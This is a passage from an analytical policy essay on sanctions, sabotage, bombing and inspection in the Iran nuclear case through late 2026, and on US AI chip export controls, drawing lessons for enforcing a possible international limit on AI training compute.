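| Natural uranium (0.7%) | 5,456 kg | 4,824 SWU | 352 days |
| Enriched to 5% | 520 kg | 1,077 SWU | 79 days |
| Enriched to 20% | 142 kg | 235 SWU | 17 days |
| Enriched to 60% | 44 kg | 56 SWU | 4 days |

Most of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade is in the early stages. Even with its centrifuges capped, a state with a large stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb within days, though building the bomb would take longer. This is why the deal also limited the uranium's purity and the size of the stockpile. A limit on AI training would need something like the stockpile rule, because a developer that stops just under a cap still has a partly trained model. If it has done half the computation for a forbidden model, its breakout time is half what it would be from scratch.

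### How snapback worked

The governments that lifted sanctions wanted to be able to restore them if Iran cheated. Ordinarily that would take a new Security Council resolution, which Russia or China could veto. JURIST's *UN Security Council revives Iran sanctions after breaches of nuclear non-proliferation treaty* describes the solution, known as snapback, as deliberately built to prevent one. The Council wrote it into Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal:

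1. A participant takes its complaint through the deal's own dispute procedure, which lasts at most 35 days unless the parties agree to extend it.
2. If that fails, the participant notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance" by Iran.
3. Any Council member may then propose a resolution to *continue* the sanctions relief. If nobody does so within ten days, the Council's president must, as the draft text in the Jewish Virtual Library recalls.
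4. The Council has to vote within 30 days of the notification.
5. If it does not adopt the resolution, the old sanctions return.

The whole process could take as little as 65 days. In step 3, the Council votes on whether to keep the sanctions relief, so a veto ends it. Russia could vote for the resolution, but it could not stop the United States from vetoing it, and restoring the sanctions required no resolution that Russia could veto.

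In the rule for when a state holds back, snapback was meant to raise p, the chance of punishment if Iran cheated. It also gave Iran a reason to worry about r, the chance of punishment if it complied, because a single participant could start the process based on its own belief that Iran was violating the deal. The United States gave Iran grounds for that worry on May 8, 2018, when President Trump announced that Washington would no longer provide the relief it had promised, although the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was in compliance. In August 2020 his administration tried to trigger snapback, arguing in a letter circulated by the United Nations (2020) that Resolution 2231 still listed the United States as a participant and that its exit had affected only a "non-binding political arrangement". Most of the Security Council rejected this argument. If it had succeeded, Iran could have lost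 its UN sanctions relief at the request of a government that had already abandoned its own commitments under the deal.

### From the American exit to the return of UN sanctions

Iran stayed within the limits for a year after Trump's announcement. In May 2019 it suspended parts of the deal and said it would go further in 60 days unless it got protection from American sanctions. This was also compellence, directed mainly at the Europeans, with a demand, a deadline and steps that Iran could reverse if they met the demand. European governments wanted to keep trading with Iran but could not meet it, because European banks and companies were more afraid of losing access to the American market.

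Iran later enriched uranium to 60 percent. The IAEA estimated its stock of this uranium at 440.9 kilograms, according to Gulf News' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). That is enough for about ten bombs, based on the arithmetic in the table above. Inspectors have not been able to verify what happened to it since Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

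On August 28, 2025, Britain, France and Germany notified the Council under the snapback clause. The resolution to continue sanctions relief did not get the nine votes it needed, so no veto was needed to block it. Russia and China then proposed a six-month delay, until April 18, 2026, to leave time for diplomacy. The Council rejected the delay on September 26, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Security Council Resolution on Technical Extension of Resolution 2231* (2025), and UN sanctions returned the next day.

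The Europeans triggered snapback when they did largely because their right to use it was due to expire on October 18, 2025, and they would have lost it if they had waited for talks to succeed. An expiring penalty creates pressure to punish early, just as the approaching start-up of the Osirak reactor pushed Israel to bomb it.

Russia, China and Iran deny that the sanctions legally returned. One of their arguments, set out in a letter circulated by the United Nations (2025), is that the complaining states had to exhaust the dispute procedure first. Iran's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called the notification "procedurally defective and substantively void". The drafters had ensured that a veto could not block the return of sanctions, but a state that objects can still declare that return void and keep trading.

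### The sanctions in December 2026

The restored UN measures freeze Iranian assets abroad, halt arms deals and penalize work on ballistic missiles, but the UN has almost no means of enforcing them. Secretary-General António Guterres proposed experts to monitor compliance, but the Security Council's members never approved them. On September 17, 2026, Russia and China vetoed an American proposal to extend the expert panel's mandate, which eleven of the fifteen members had supported. A week earlier, Kossaify (2026), in *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*, had reported that the committee overseeing the sanctions could not function either. In October, Massoud (2026), in *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*, reported that the United States was seeking a monitoring body outside the Council's control. The French ambassador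 had suggested a similar arrangement, modeled on the one that replaced the UN's North Korea experts after a Russian veto.

American pressure on Iran has become much heavier since the United States and Israel went to war with it in February 2026. A memorandum to end the war briefly eased that pressure in June. American officials said Iran could sell oil as soon as it signed (The Korea Times' *Tehran can immediately sell oil upon signing US-Iran deal, US official says* (2026)), and the Treasury issued a license allowing sales for 60 days. The United States revoked the license about two weeks later, on July 7, hours after the British military reported that projectiles had struck three tankers in the Strait of Hormuz (Deccan Chronicle's *US Revokes License that Authorized Sale of Iranian Oil* (2026)).

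In August, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a wider campaign called Operation Economic Outcast. By November, the Treasury reported that Iran had loaded no oil onto ships since the campaign began (Newsroom America's *Treasury Sanctions Iranian "Oil Trustees" Accused of Pocketing Regime Oil Revenue* (2026)). That is a far greater loss than in 2012, but it cannot be attributed entirely to the sanctions, because the US Navy is also blockading Iranian ports, which physically prevents exports regardless of what buyers and banks decide.

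Iran has not given in. In September it discussed a phased deal with the United States to reopen the strait in exchange for an end to the US blockade (The Straits Times' *US and Iran discuss phased deal to reopen Hormuz* (2026)). As of December 7 the talks had stalled. Iran was asking for its frozen assets, relief from oil sanctions and an end to the blockade, according to Geo News' *Iran says US sanctions won't raise diplomatic leverage* (2026). Its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, acknowledged that the sanctions were doing harm.

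### Did the sanctions work?

Supporters of sanctions point to the order of events. Economic pressure peaked in 2012 and 2013, Iranians elected a president who had campaigned on getting sanctions relief, and a deal followed. There is less evidence that the supply bans worked. Iran installed thousands of centrifuges while the bans were in force, though it might have installed more, or better ones, without them.

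Another view is that Iran agreed because the United States changed its demand. The Security Council had told Iran to suspend enrichment, and for years the United States wanted Iran to give it up entirely. In secret talks in Oman, American negotiators indicated that Iran could keep a limited program, and an interim agreement in November 2013 accepted this in principle. Iranian leaders had long called enrichment a national right, so they could present limits as a compromise but would have had to present a complete stop as a defeat.

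The decision rule helps show that these explanations are compatible. Suppose, using invented numbers, that cheating is worth 40 before any punishment, and that sanctions of H = 80 follow with probability 0.8. Iran's leaders would lose 50, in pride and technology, by giving up enrichment altogether, and 15 by accepting limits.

| Sanctions | Demand | r | Value of proceeding | Value of complying | Result |
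|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Limits | 0 | 40 | −15 | Proceeds |
| Yes | No enrichment | 0 | −24 | −50 | Proceeds |
| Yes | Limits | 0 | −24 | −15 | Complies |
| Yes | Limits | 0.2 | −24 | −31 | Proceeds |

In this example, neither the pressure nor the concession works alone. Nobody can test whether the real values in 2013 were like these, but the history fits the table better than it fits the claim that sanctions alone made Iran accept a deal. The heavier sanctions after 2018, which came with broader demands, produced no comparable agreement, and Iran expanded its enrichment.

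Studying one country may also miss the cases where sanctions succeed. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, found that since the late 1970s sanctions have failed to halt nuclear weapons programs already under way but have deterred states from starting them. He attributes this to a selection effect. Governments that depend heavily on the United States for trade or protection anticipate sanctions and never start a program, so the states that do start one, and that the United States then punishes, are mostly those with the least to lose.

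Suppose twenty states consider a weapons program. Sixteen depend on the United States and drop the idea, four go ahead, and sanctions stop one of the four. A historian who counted only imposed sanctions would report a success rate of 25 percent, although the policy could have held back as many as seventeen of the twenty. The true number would be lower, because some of the sixteen would have lost interest anyway. Still, Miller's finding agrees with Schelling's reasons for thinking that it is easier to deter than to compel. Iran was close to the worst possible target because it had been cut off from the United States for a generation and already had a program.

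### Why a target might not believe the promise

The last row of the table above differs from the successful one only in r, the chance of punishment despite compliance. At 20 percent the bargain fails, and the threshold is about 11 percent. Schelling stressed the promise not to punish a state that complies as well as the threat, but most later research concentrated on threats. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, argue that the credibility of the promise depends on power and on a reputation for restraint. Power makes the threat more believable but the promise less so, which fits Sechser's suggestion about why powerful challengers often fail.

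The political scientist Reid Pauly calls this the assurance dilemma and uses the Iranian negotiations as his case in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (2024). In *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion of his book *The Art of Coercion*, he writes that the steps coercers take to make their threats more severe and more believable undermine their assurances.

Miller credits the US Congress with making the threat of sanctions credible by writing it into legislation in the 1970s. Congress also wrote much of the later pressure on Iran into law, which made it hard to lift. President Obama could not get those laws repealed, so he delivered relief mostly through waivers that the president had to keep renewing, and President Trump stopped renewing them. A reviewer in a roundtable published by the scholarly forum ISSF saw Trump's exit from the deal as a sign of how tempted presidents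 are to abandon the other party's commitments. If each presidential term carried a one-in-four chance of withdrawal, a deal would have a 42 percent chance of surviving three terms.

The license that Washington granted and revoked in the summer of 2026 is harder to judge. From the American side, relief depended on Iran's behavior and ended when Iran misbehaved, as conditional relief should. But an Iranian official might have concluded that no buyer, bank or insurer could plan around relief that the United States could cancel at short notice. Short licenses let the enforcer withdraw relief quickly, which also makes the relief worth less to the target.

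The stated purpose of the August campaign probably made matters worse. Davis Polk's *U.S. continues to ratchet up sanctions against trade with Iran* (2026) describes the aims as reopening the strait and reaching a durable peace, both of which Iran could agree to. But Bessent said the objective was to cut every lifeline of "this tyrannical regime until Tehran stands alone" (Michigan Public's *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent unveils new U.S. economic sanctions to isolate Iran* (2026)), and the U.S. Treasury said of the Iranian threat in its announcement, "We are ending it." Leaders who believe the enforcer wants them gone have little to gain by reopening a strait. Araghchi said in December that "there is no trust" (ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026)).

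### What a compute agreement could copy

The drafters of a compute agreement could copy snapback's reversed vote. If inspectors or a member reported a forbidden training run, penalties agreed in advance would take effect unless the members voted to withhold them, so a single ally of the violator could not block them. The drafters should apply the same rule to the monitoring body. On Iran, the penalties returned automatically, but the experts assigned to monitor them needed further approval, which Russia and China blocked. The drafters should also avoid an expiry date that forces members to either impose the penalties or lose the power to do so.

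Letting any one member trigger the penalties is riskier. Suppose six states can each trigger them, that they decide independently, and that the harm is again H = 80. Each state has a 5 percent chance of triggering them without good reason and a 50 percent chance of being willing to trigger them after a real violation.

| States needed to trigger | p, punished after cheating | r, punished after complying | Force of the threat, (p − r)H |
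|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.98 | 0.26 | 58 |
| Two | 0.89 | 0.03 | 69 |

Requiring a second signature makes punishment somewhat less certain but strengthens the threat, because a state that complies has much less reason to fear punishment. However, real governments do not decide independently, and if two close allies always acted together, the second signature would add little. A treaty might therefore require a signature from each of two rival groups, or a finding by inspectors.

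Staged relief could also apply to AI. Under the 2013 interim agreement, Iran received some of its frozen oil money in installments as it met its commitments. A compute agreement could release chips in batches, each after inspectors had confirmed the last step, so that neither side had to trust the other with everything at once. Miller (2019) recommends making relief prompt and meaningful, with export credits and clear rules about which business is legal. He also advises putting nonproliferation ahead of other disputes, even if that means lifting some sanctions imposed for other reasons. Under an AI agreement, a state that shut down its training run would then get its chips even if it was still in dispute with the enforcer over trade or territory.

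Such penalties would probably work best on countries that depend on the United States or China for trade, finance or chips. Miller's finding suggests that these countries would be deterred before they started, but it applies least to the United States and China themselves.

If the United States were the violator, other countries could not threaten to cut it off from the dollar, the threat that gave secondary sanctions their force. They could withhold goods that American chipmakers need, but that would be closer to denial. If China were the violator, the enforcers would be hurting one of their largest trading partners, and China might well doubt that they would persist. Davis Polk noted that even in its August 2026 campaign against Iran, Washington threatened measures against Iran's trading partners without imposing them at first. A treaty could remove China's veto over the penalties, but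 China could still refuse to recognize them, as it does with the sanctions on Iran, and press its suppliers and customers to do the same.

Sanctions are also slow. The 2015 deal came nine years after the first UN sanctions and three years after the European oil embargo, whereas a large training run takes months.

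## Sabotage and bombing of Iran's nuclear sites, 2010 to 2026

Sabotage and bombing act much faster than sanctions. The United States and Israel have used both against Iran's nuclear program, most importantly through the Stuxnet malware that researchers discovered in 2010, the air strikes of June 2025, and the war that began on February 28, 2026. As far as anyone outside Iran knows, its main enrichment plants are now out of action. But inspectors can no longer account for almost ten tonnes of uranium that Iran had enriched before the bombing.

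### Stuxnet and later sabotage

Stuxnet made centrifuges at Natanz spin at speeds that wrecked them while the operators' screens showed nothing unusual. Most researchers attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has admitted building it. The American analyst David Albright and two colleagues estimated in December 2010 that it had destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges, a little over a tenth of the nearly 9,000 that Iran had installed there. David Sanger, who reported on the operation for The New York Times in 2012, instead compared the loss with the 5,000 centrifuges then spinning, which makes it about a fifth.

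Iran replaced the broken machines within months. Enrichment at Natanz stopped completely for only about a week, in November 2010, and Iran produced more low-enriched uranium that year than the year before. Still, Sanger reported internal American estimates that the sabotage had delayed Iran's nuclear program by 18 months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka disputed this in the RUSI Journal in 2013, pointing out that Iran's enrichment capacity had grown during the period when Stuxnet was supposedly destroying it.

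The direct loss was small. If a fifth of the working centrifuges stood idle for a whole year, the plant lost about ten weeks of output. A delay of 18 months would mean that Iran would otherwise have expanded much faster, and that engineers lost a lot of time looking for the fault. This is possible, but nobody has shown it.

Stuxnet was physical prevention and came with no demand. The Security Council was telling Iran to suspend enrichment at the time, but nobody offered to stop the sabotage if it did, and Iran did not know it was being sabotaged. Sanger reported that the planners wanted Iranian engineers to blame themselves for the failures, and that one purpose of the operation was to persuade Israel that it didn't need to bomb Iran.

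IAEA inspectors stayed throughout, and the agency's cameras recorded workers carrying centrifuges out of the plant. Outsiders relied largely on these recordings to estimate the damage and see how quickly Iran repaired it.

Later sabotage did more harm to inspection. In November 2020 attackers killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, Iran's leading nuclear weapons scientist, and within days the Iranian parliament passed a law that ordered more enrichment and threatened to restrict inspectors unless Iran got sanctions relief. The killing was only one cause of the law, since parliament was already working on the bill and the American exit from the 2015 deal had given it a reason. In February 2021 Iran carried out the threat and stopped applying the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors access to more places and information. The IAEA could no longer monitor the workshops where Iran makes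 centrifuges. In April 2021, two days after an explosion cut the power at Natanz, Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 percent.

### The strikes of June 2025

Israel attacked Iran on June 13, 2025, bombing nuclear sites and killing scientists and military commanders. The United States joined on June 22, using bombs designed to reach deep underground. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) lists seven damaged facilities that had held nuclear material: two enrichment plants at Natanz, a third inside a mountain at Fordow, and four plants at Isfahan that convert uranium or make fuel. The attacks also damaged an unfinished reactor at Khondab.

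President Trump said that the strikes had obliterated the enrichment sites. A leaked Defense Intelligence Agency assessment put the delay at a few months, while the Pentagon later put it at around two years. Iranian officials first called the damage superficial and later called it serious. Some of this disagreement is about what the strikes delayed, since starting up a few hundred surviving centrifuges takes far less time than rebuilding three plants. The lowest estimate now looks too low for the plants, since Iranian officials were still saying five months after the strikes that the damage had stopped enrichment, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

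The next table uses the IAEA's estimate of how much uranium Iran had on the day Israel attacked, and the quantities and enrichment work per bomb calculated in the section on sanctions. The last column assumes a hidden plant that performs 1,000 SWU a year, which would take about 170 of Iran's more advanced centrifuges at roughly 6 SWU a year each.

| Purity | Iran's stock as uranium gas | Enough for | Time for the hidden plant to make one bomb's worth |
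|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | – | – | 4.8 years |
| Up to 5% | 6,024 kg | 11 bombs | 13 months |
| Up to 20% | 184 kg | 1 bomb | 12 weeks |
| Up to 60% | 441 kg | 10 bombs | 3 weeks |

A state that has lost both its centrifuges and its uranium has to start at the top of the table, but one that still has its uranium can start at the bottom, with a plant that would fit in a workshop. It would then still have to build the weapon. The strikes denied Iran industrial-scale enrichment for at least several months and probably much longer, but how long they delayed a bomb depends on whether Iran can still reach the 60 percent uranium.

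Iran may have moved some of it. On the day of the first attack, Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi wrote to the IAEA that Iran would "adopt special measures to protect our nuclear equipment and materials". Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, replied the same day that Iran had to declare any transfer, but Iran has declared none.

### How the attacks ended inspection

The agency stopped inspecting when the bombing began, and by the end of June it had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety. Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation only afterward, on July 2. The attacks would therefore have interrupted inspection even if Iran had wanted to keep all its promises.

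Iran then prolonged the interruption in inspections. In September 2025 Grossi and Araghchi agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspectors to return, but Iran did nothing to carry them out. It formally ended the agreement on November 20, the day the IAEA's board passed a resolution demanding information about the uranium. Asked again in early 2026, Iran answered that continuing threats made normal inspection "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Iran probably refused both for that reason and because an enemy that doesn't know where the uranium is can't bomb it.

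Under its own standards, the IAEA should check highly enriched uranium every month. IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026) gives only an estimate of Iran's stock as of June 13, 2025. The agency could not determine the stock's current size or location, how many centrifuges Iran had, or whether Iran was enriching. It also does not know the exact location of one of the four declared enrichment plants, a new one at Isfahan that Iran told it about in June 2025. Inspectors were due to visit the plant on the day Israel attacked.

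Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that in the quarter before November 2026 the IAEA inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power station. Western governments complained that the agency had lost "continuity of knowledge", the unbroken record of what was where. Returning inspectors could weigh the uranium that Iran showed them, but if 50 kilograms were missing, they would have to work out whether it was buried under rubble or had been taken to a workshop.

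Inspectors keeping a register of AI chips would have the same problem. If a strike hit a data center and inspectors could not return for a year, they might find 20,000 chips where the register listed 30,000. The missing 10,000 might have been destroyed or might be running somewhere else. An enforcer planning to rely on inspection after a strike would need an agreement beforehand on how soon inspectors would return and what the bombed state had to report. Such an agreement might not be enough, since Iran already had a legal duty to report on its damaged sites without delay.

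### The war of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked again on February 28, 2026, two days after American and Iranian negotiators had met in Geneva. This was a much larger war, and most of it was not about nuclear sites. JNS's *Six months on, Israel waiting in the wings* gives Israeli military figures of about 36,000 munitions dropped by the two air forces. The attackers killed Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei, and Iran fired missiles at Israel and the Gulf states and closed the Strait of Hormuz. (It also struck data centers in the Gulf.)

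The damage to nuclear sites that the IAEA could see was modest by comparison. Satellite images showed damage to the entrance buildings of the main Natanz plant, which the 2025 strikes had already hit, and severe damage to a plant at Khondab that makes heavy water, which some reactors need. One attack damaged a structure 350 meters from the Bushehr reactor. The attackers had few known enrichment plants left to destroy. By September, according to Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026), Trump had repeatedly threatened to strike Pickaxe Mountain, a deep tunnel complex near Natanz.

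Pakistan helped arrange a ceasefire in April and then a memorandum, which both presidents signed on June 17. The Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026) describes the memorandum's nuclear terms. Iran repeated its promise never to build nuclear weapons, and the two sides agreed that Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium on site under IAEA supervision. They left the future of enrichment to 60 days of talks. In return, the United States promised to end all its sanctions.

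The ceasefire broke down within two weeks, over attacks on ships. The 60 days ran out in August without a nuclear deal (Davenport, *Trump Threatens Economic Warfare on Iran*, 2026). At the end of that month, the United States hit an Iranian island and Iran fired missiles at two American air bases in Jordan (Reuters, *US, Iran strikes shatter month-long fighting lull*, 2026). The conflict has since been mainly economic, and negotiators have made little progress. On November 21, webindia123 carried a report that the uranium stockpile had stalled the talks (*Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict*, 2026).

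The IAEA asked on November 13 to visit the Isfahan tunnels, where it believes Iran stores much of the uranium, because satellite images showed vehicles coming and going at the entrance. Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) suggests that the agency fears Iran is moving uranium toward the enrichment plant that inspectors have not visited. Nobody has published evidence that Iran has resumed enrichment, but this is less reassuring than it would have been before June 2025 because inspectors cannot check.

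### Prevention or compellence

The bombing may have been physical prevention, which did not need Iran's agreement, or compellence, meant to make Iran's leaders accept American terms.

The 2025 strikes fit the first reading well. They hit things that enrichment needs, and enrichment stopped without Iran's consent. In his address on the night of the American strikes, Trump said the objective was to destroy Iran's enrichment capacity, but he also told Iran to make peace or face much larger attacks. The timing also suggests compellence, because Israel attacked just after the roughly 60 days Trump had given Iran to reach a deal. The morning after the address, Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, said the mission was not about regime change, but later that day Trump asked online why there wouldn't be a regime change.

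Before the 2026 war, the administration demanded that Iran completely dismantle its nuclear and missile programs, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *The U.S.-Israeli Joint War on Iran*. This was compellence, but Iran had strong reasons to refuse, since complying would have left it with little to defend itself. Killing the head of state is hard to classify as either compellence or denial, because it doesn't destroy any centrifuges and it leaves his successors unsure whether complying would keep them alive.

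Within about a day in July 2026, American officials gave several incompatible accounts of one round of strikes. Schogol (2026), in *US strikes more than 80 targets as Trump calls Iran ceasefire ‘over’*, quotes the military as saying that it acted "to impose heavy costs" for attacks on tankers, a rationale of punishment. Hegseth gave a rationale of denial, saying in remarks reported by the military news site TWZ that the targets were anything Iran used to harass shipping or thought it had rebuilt. Trump said he didn't want to deal with Iran, a statement that did not specify what Iran could do to end the strikes. The Strait of Hormuz had been open before the war. By July 2026, reopening it seemed to be the main objective, an analyst told the Washington Examiner in *US enters new normal of increased strikes against Iran*.

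Trump's signals in November were also hard to read. On November 4 he said he would "do it again because long term, it's the only answer". On November 8 he gave CNN his clearest indication yet that diplomacy could avert another major round of fighting, according to *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (Salem, 2026). On November 12 he said that the United States did not need a deal.

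An Iranian official applying the decision rule would have to guess which concession, if any, would stop the attacks. It might involve the uranium, the missiles, the strait or the government itself. Iran was also in talks with the United States before both campaigns began, so negotiating had not kept it safe. Both problems raise r, the chance of suffering harm despite complying, and so weaken the threat even though nobody doubts that the United States can carry it out.

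The vagueness that Schelling thought could spare a target humiliation worked poorly here because officials' public demands were so large. It also left other governments unable to tell whether the United States punishes enrichment to 60 percent, enrichment of any kind, or hostility to the United States.

Whichever purpose officials had, the two kinds of pressure achieved different things. Bombing destroyed centrifuges without Iran's cooperation, but accounting for the uranium required it. The June memorandum offered to end sanctions to obtain that cooperation.

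### The reply that diplomacy had already failed

Supporters of the strikes answer that Iran would not have been well inspected without them. By June 2025 Iran was the only non-nuclear-weapon state in the NPT to have enriched uranium to 60 percent, and it had kept inspectors out of its centrifuge workshops for four years. On June 12, the day before Israel attacked, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement over undeclared nuclear material and sites. Ray Takeyh writes in *The End of Nuclear Diplomacy*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, that the 2015 deal, with its expiring limits, never had lasting political support in the United States, and that Israel doubted the IAEA could monitor Iran at all.

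This argument is good on diplomacy but weaker on inspection. Diplomacy had failed to keep Iran from building up the stockpile, although Iran began doing so only after the United States left a deal that Iran was complying with. But inspectors had verified 432.9 of the 440.9 kilograms (98 percent) of uranium enriched to 60 percent, the most dangerous material in the country, even though they lacked much information about centrifuges and past work.

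It is also disputed whether diplomacy still had a chance in February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran* describes the proposal Iran made in Geneva two days before the war. Under the proposal, Iran would pause enrichment for several years, then resume it to fuel planned research reactors, without building up a stock of enriched uranium gas, and would accept broad IAEA oversight. The association had not seen the document and relied on officials' descriptions. It faults the American envoy Steve Witkoff for misunderstanding the proposal, but also thinks Iran based the size of its future program on an overly ambitious plan for reactors.

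The 2025 strikes may partly explain why Iran made this offer, as a supporter of force could argue. But a pause would have required little of Iran, because its plants were already in ruins. The oversight would have been worth more, because the bombing had ended it.

### Why one strike leads to another

Israeli policymakers use the phrase "mowing the grass" for strikes that only delay a program and have to be repeated. The 2025 and 2026 campaigns were eight months apart. If each strike delays a program by two years and the target keeps rebuilding, an enforcer that wants to hold the program back for a decade has to plan on about five strikes.

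The list of targets also tends to grow. Takeyh reports that Israel expects Iran to build a bomb only once it has restored its conventional forces and feels secure. On that view, Israel has to strike when Iran rebuilds its air defenses and missiles, even if Iran is not enriching uranium. This makes sense for a government that wants to be able to strike again. To Iran, it looks like a policy of keeping the country permanently defenseless, and Iran cannot end it by giving up enrichment.

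The target of such a campaign learns how to survive the next attack. Takeyh expects Iran to give up large plants under mountains and build many small workshops, hoping that its enemies will miss some. If it builds ten and the enforcer has a 90 percent chance of finding each one, the chance of finding all ten is 35 percent. If the loss of inspectors cuts the chance for each to 70 percent, the chance of finding all ten drops to 3 percent. According to the earlier table, one missed workshop with access to the 60 percent uranium could produce enough material for a bomb in about three weeks.

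The campaign may also have made Iran want a nuclear weapon more. Khamenei had resisted calls from the Revolutionary Guards to change the country's nuclear doctrine, and the attackers killed him. Takeyh thinks the lesson for Khamenei's successors is that states with nuclear weapons do not get bombed. Nobody outside Iran knows whether the new leaders have decided to build one. They have reason to fear that Israel or the United States would find out before they finished.

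The enforcer must also stay willing to fight. After the Republicans lost the midterm elections in November 2026, Vice President JD Vance wrote, "The reason we lost is the war." The Arms Control Association thinks that opposition from both parties makes another escalation unlikely. If Iran's leaders agree, they may conclude that they only have to hide the uranium until American voters tire of the war.

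Bombing illegal data centers would lead to a similar campaign if the violator could replace its chips. The enforcer would have to keep finding new sites, which would get smaller as algorithms improved, and would be tempted to attack chip factories, power stations and air defenses to sustain the campaign. By the third year, strikes that began as enforcement of a narrow limit on training could look much like a war on the country's economy.

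## US export controls on AI chips, as denial and as leverage over China

Since October 2022, the United States has forbidden companies to sell Chinese buyers the most powerful AI chips and the machines that make them. It has done this without military force or a treaty. Since 2025, the Trump administration has also given up parts of these export controls in exchange for revenue and Chinese minerals, and some writers now want to use the controls to bargain for a joint slowdown in AI.

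### What the controls withhold

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export office of the US Commerce Department, issued export rules in October 2022 and extended them in 2023 and 2024. Earlier American restrictions had mostly named particular Chinese companies. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) calls the 2022 rules a decisive shift because they directly targeted the computing infrastructure behind advanced AI.

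BIS scores a chip's performance by multiplying the trillions of operations it performs per second by the number of bits in each number it handles. An Nvidia H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores 15,832. The limit in 2022 was 4,800, but it applied only to chips that could also exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, slowed the H100's connections and sold the modified chip to China as the H800. In 2023 BIS dropped the connection-speed requirement and added further limits, one of them at 2,400. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores 2,368.

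| Nvidia chip | Score | Could Chinese companies buy it legally? |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | No, since October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,832 | Yes, until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | Yes, until April 2025; with a license since that summer |
| H200 | 15,832 | No at first; with a license since early 2026 |

The United States now licenses the H200, which scores more than three times the original limit. It matches the H100's score but has more and faster memory.

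The controls on chipmaking tools are meant to stop China from making advanced AI chips itself. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, and the Netherlands has never let it ship them to China. The United States also barred Americans from helping advanced Chinese chip factories, and Japan and the Netherlands added their own controls in 2023. Chiu (2026), in *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions*, reports that China's new lithography machines of the next-best kind are not yet ready for production, and that American and allied companies are speeding China's progress by continuing to service equipment there.

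The third set of controls covers supply through other countries. Washington claims authority over chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so a Taiwanese factory needs permission to make them for China. In 2023 BIS began requiring licenses for sales to several dozen other countries, to keep buyers there from reselling chips to China. Until November 2026, however, a Chinese company could legally rent the same chips in a foreign data center.

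The original controls were a form of denial, since the United States withheld inputs to AI training without demanding anything in return. They were less targeted than enforcement of a training limit would be, because they applied to chips for hospitals as well as for AI developers.

### From a barrier to a price

From 2025 the administration began to exchange parts of the controls for other things:

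| Date | What the United States did | What it received |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Repealed the diffusion rule | Nothing from China |
| August 2025 | Licensed H20 sales | 15 percent of the revenue |
| October 2025 | Suspended its affiliates rule | A pause in new Chinese rare-earth controls |
| December 2025 | Agreed to H200 sales | 25 percent of the revenue |

The diffusion rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last days, would have sorted countries into tiers and capped how many chips most of them could buy. The Trump administration repealed it before companies had to comply. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed a replacement that kept the tiers, did more against smuggling, and used chips as leverage. Beijing could learn little from the repeal about whether the US would trade away its controls, since China had made no concessions in return. But the administration left Southeast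 Asian data centers largely open to Chinese customers for another 18 months.

In April 2025 the administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China on security grounds, and Nvidia wrote off billions of dollars of inventory. In July the administration reversed the decision, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked to a trade deal over rare-earth magnets. In August Nvidia and its American competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from such sales. President Trump had first asked for 20 percent, according to *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026).

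Chatham House's *Trump's AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) objected that the levy did not address Washington's security concerns. A chip is no less dangerous in Chinese hands because Nvidia has paid the US Treasury a share of the revenue. The geopolitical consultancy RANE (2025) expected the deal to embolden Beijing to seek looser controls, which would be a natural response now that Washington has shown it is willing to bargain over them.

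China learned from its October 2025 deal with the United States that retaliation works. In late September, the United States had adopted the affiliates rule, which extended its restrictions to majority-owned subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies. On October 9, China announced controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets and other products. China refines about 90 percent of the world's supply. Like the American chip rules, the controls applied to foreign companies, which would need a Chinese license to export goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of the value. Three weeks later, the two countries suspended both measures. TBPN Digest's *Former NSC official Chris McGuire on the US-China tech freeze* (2025) describes this as a freeze-for-freeze agreement.

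China's move was compellence, and in three weeks it won a concession on a rule that the United States had justified on national security grounds. But the limits on chips and tools stayed in place, and China gave up a measure that had also drawn an American threat of 100 percent tariffs.

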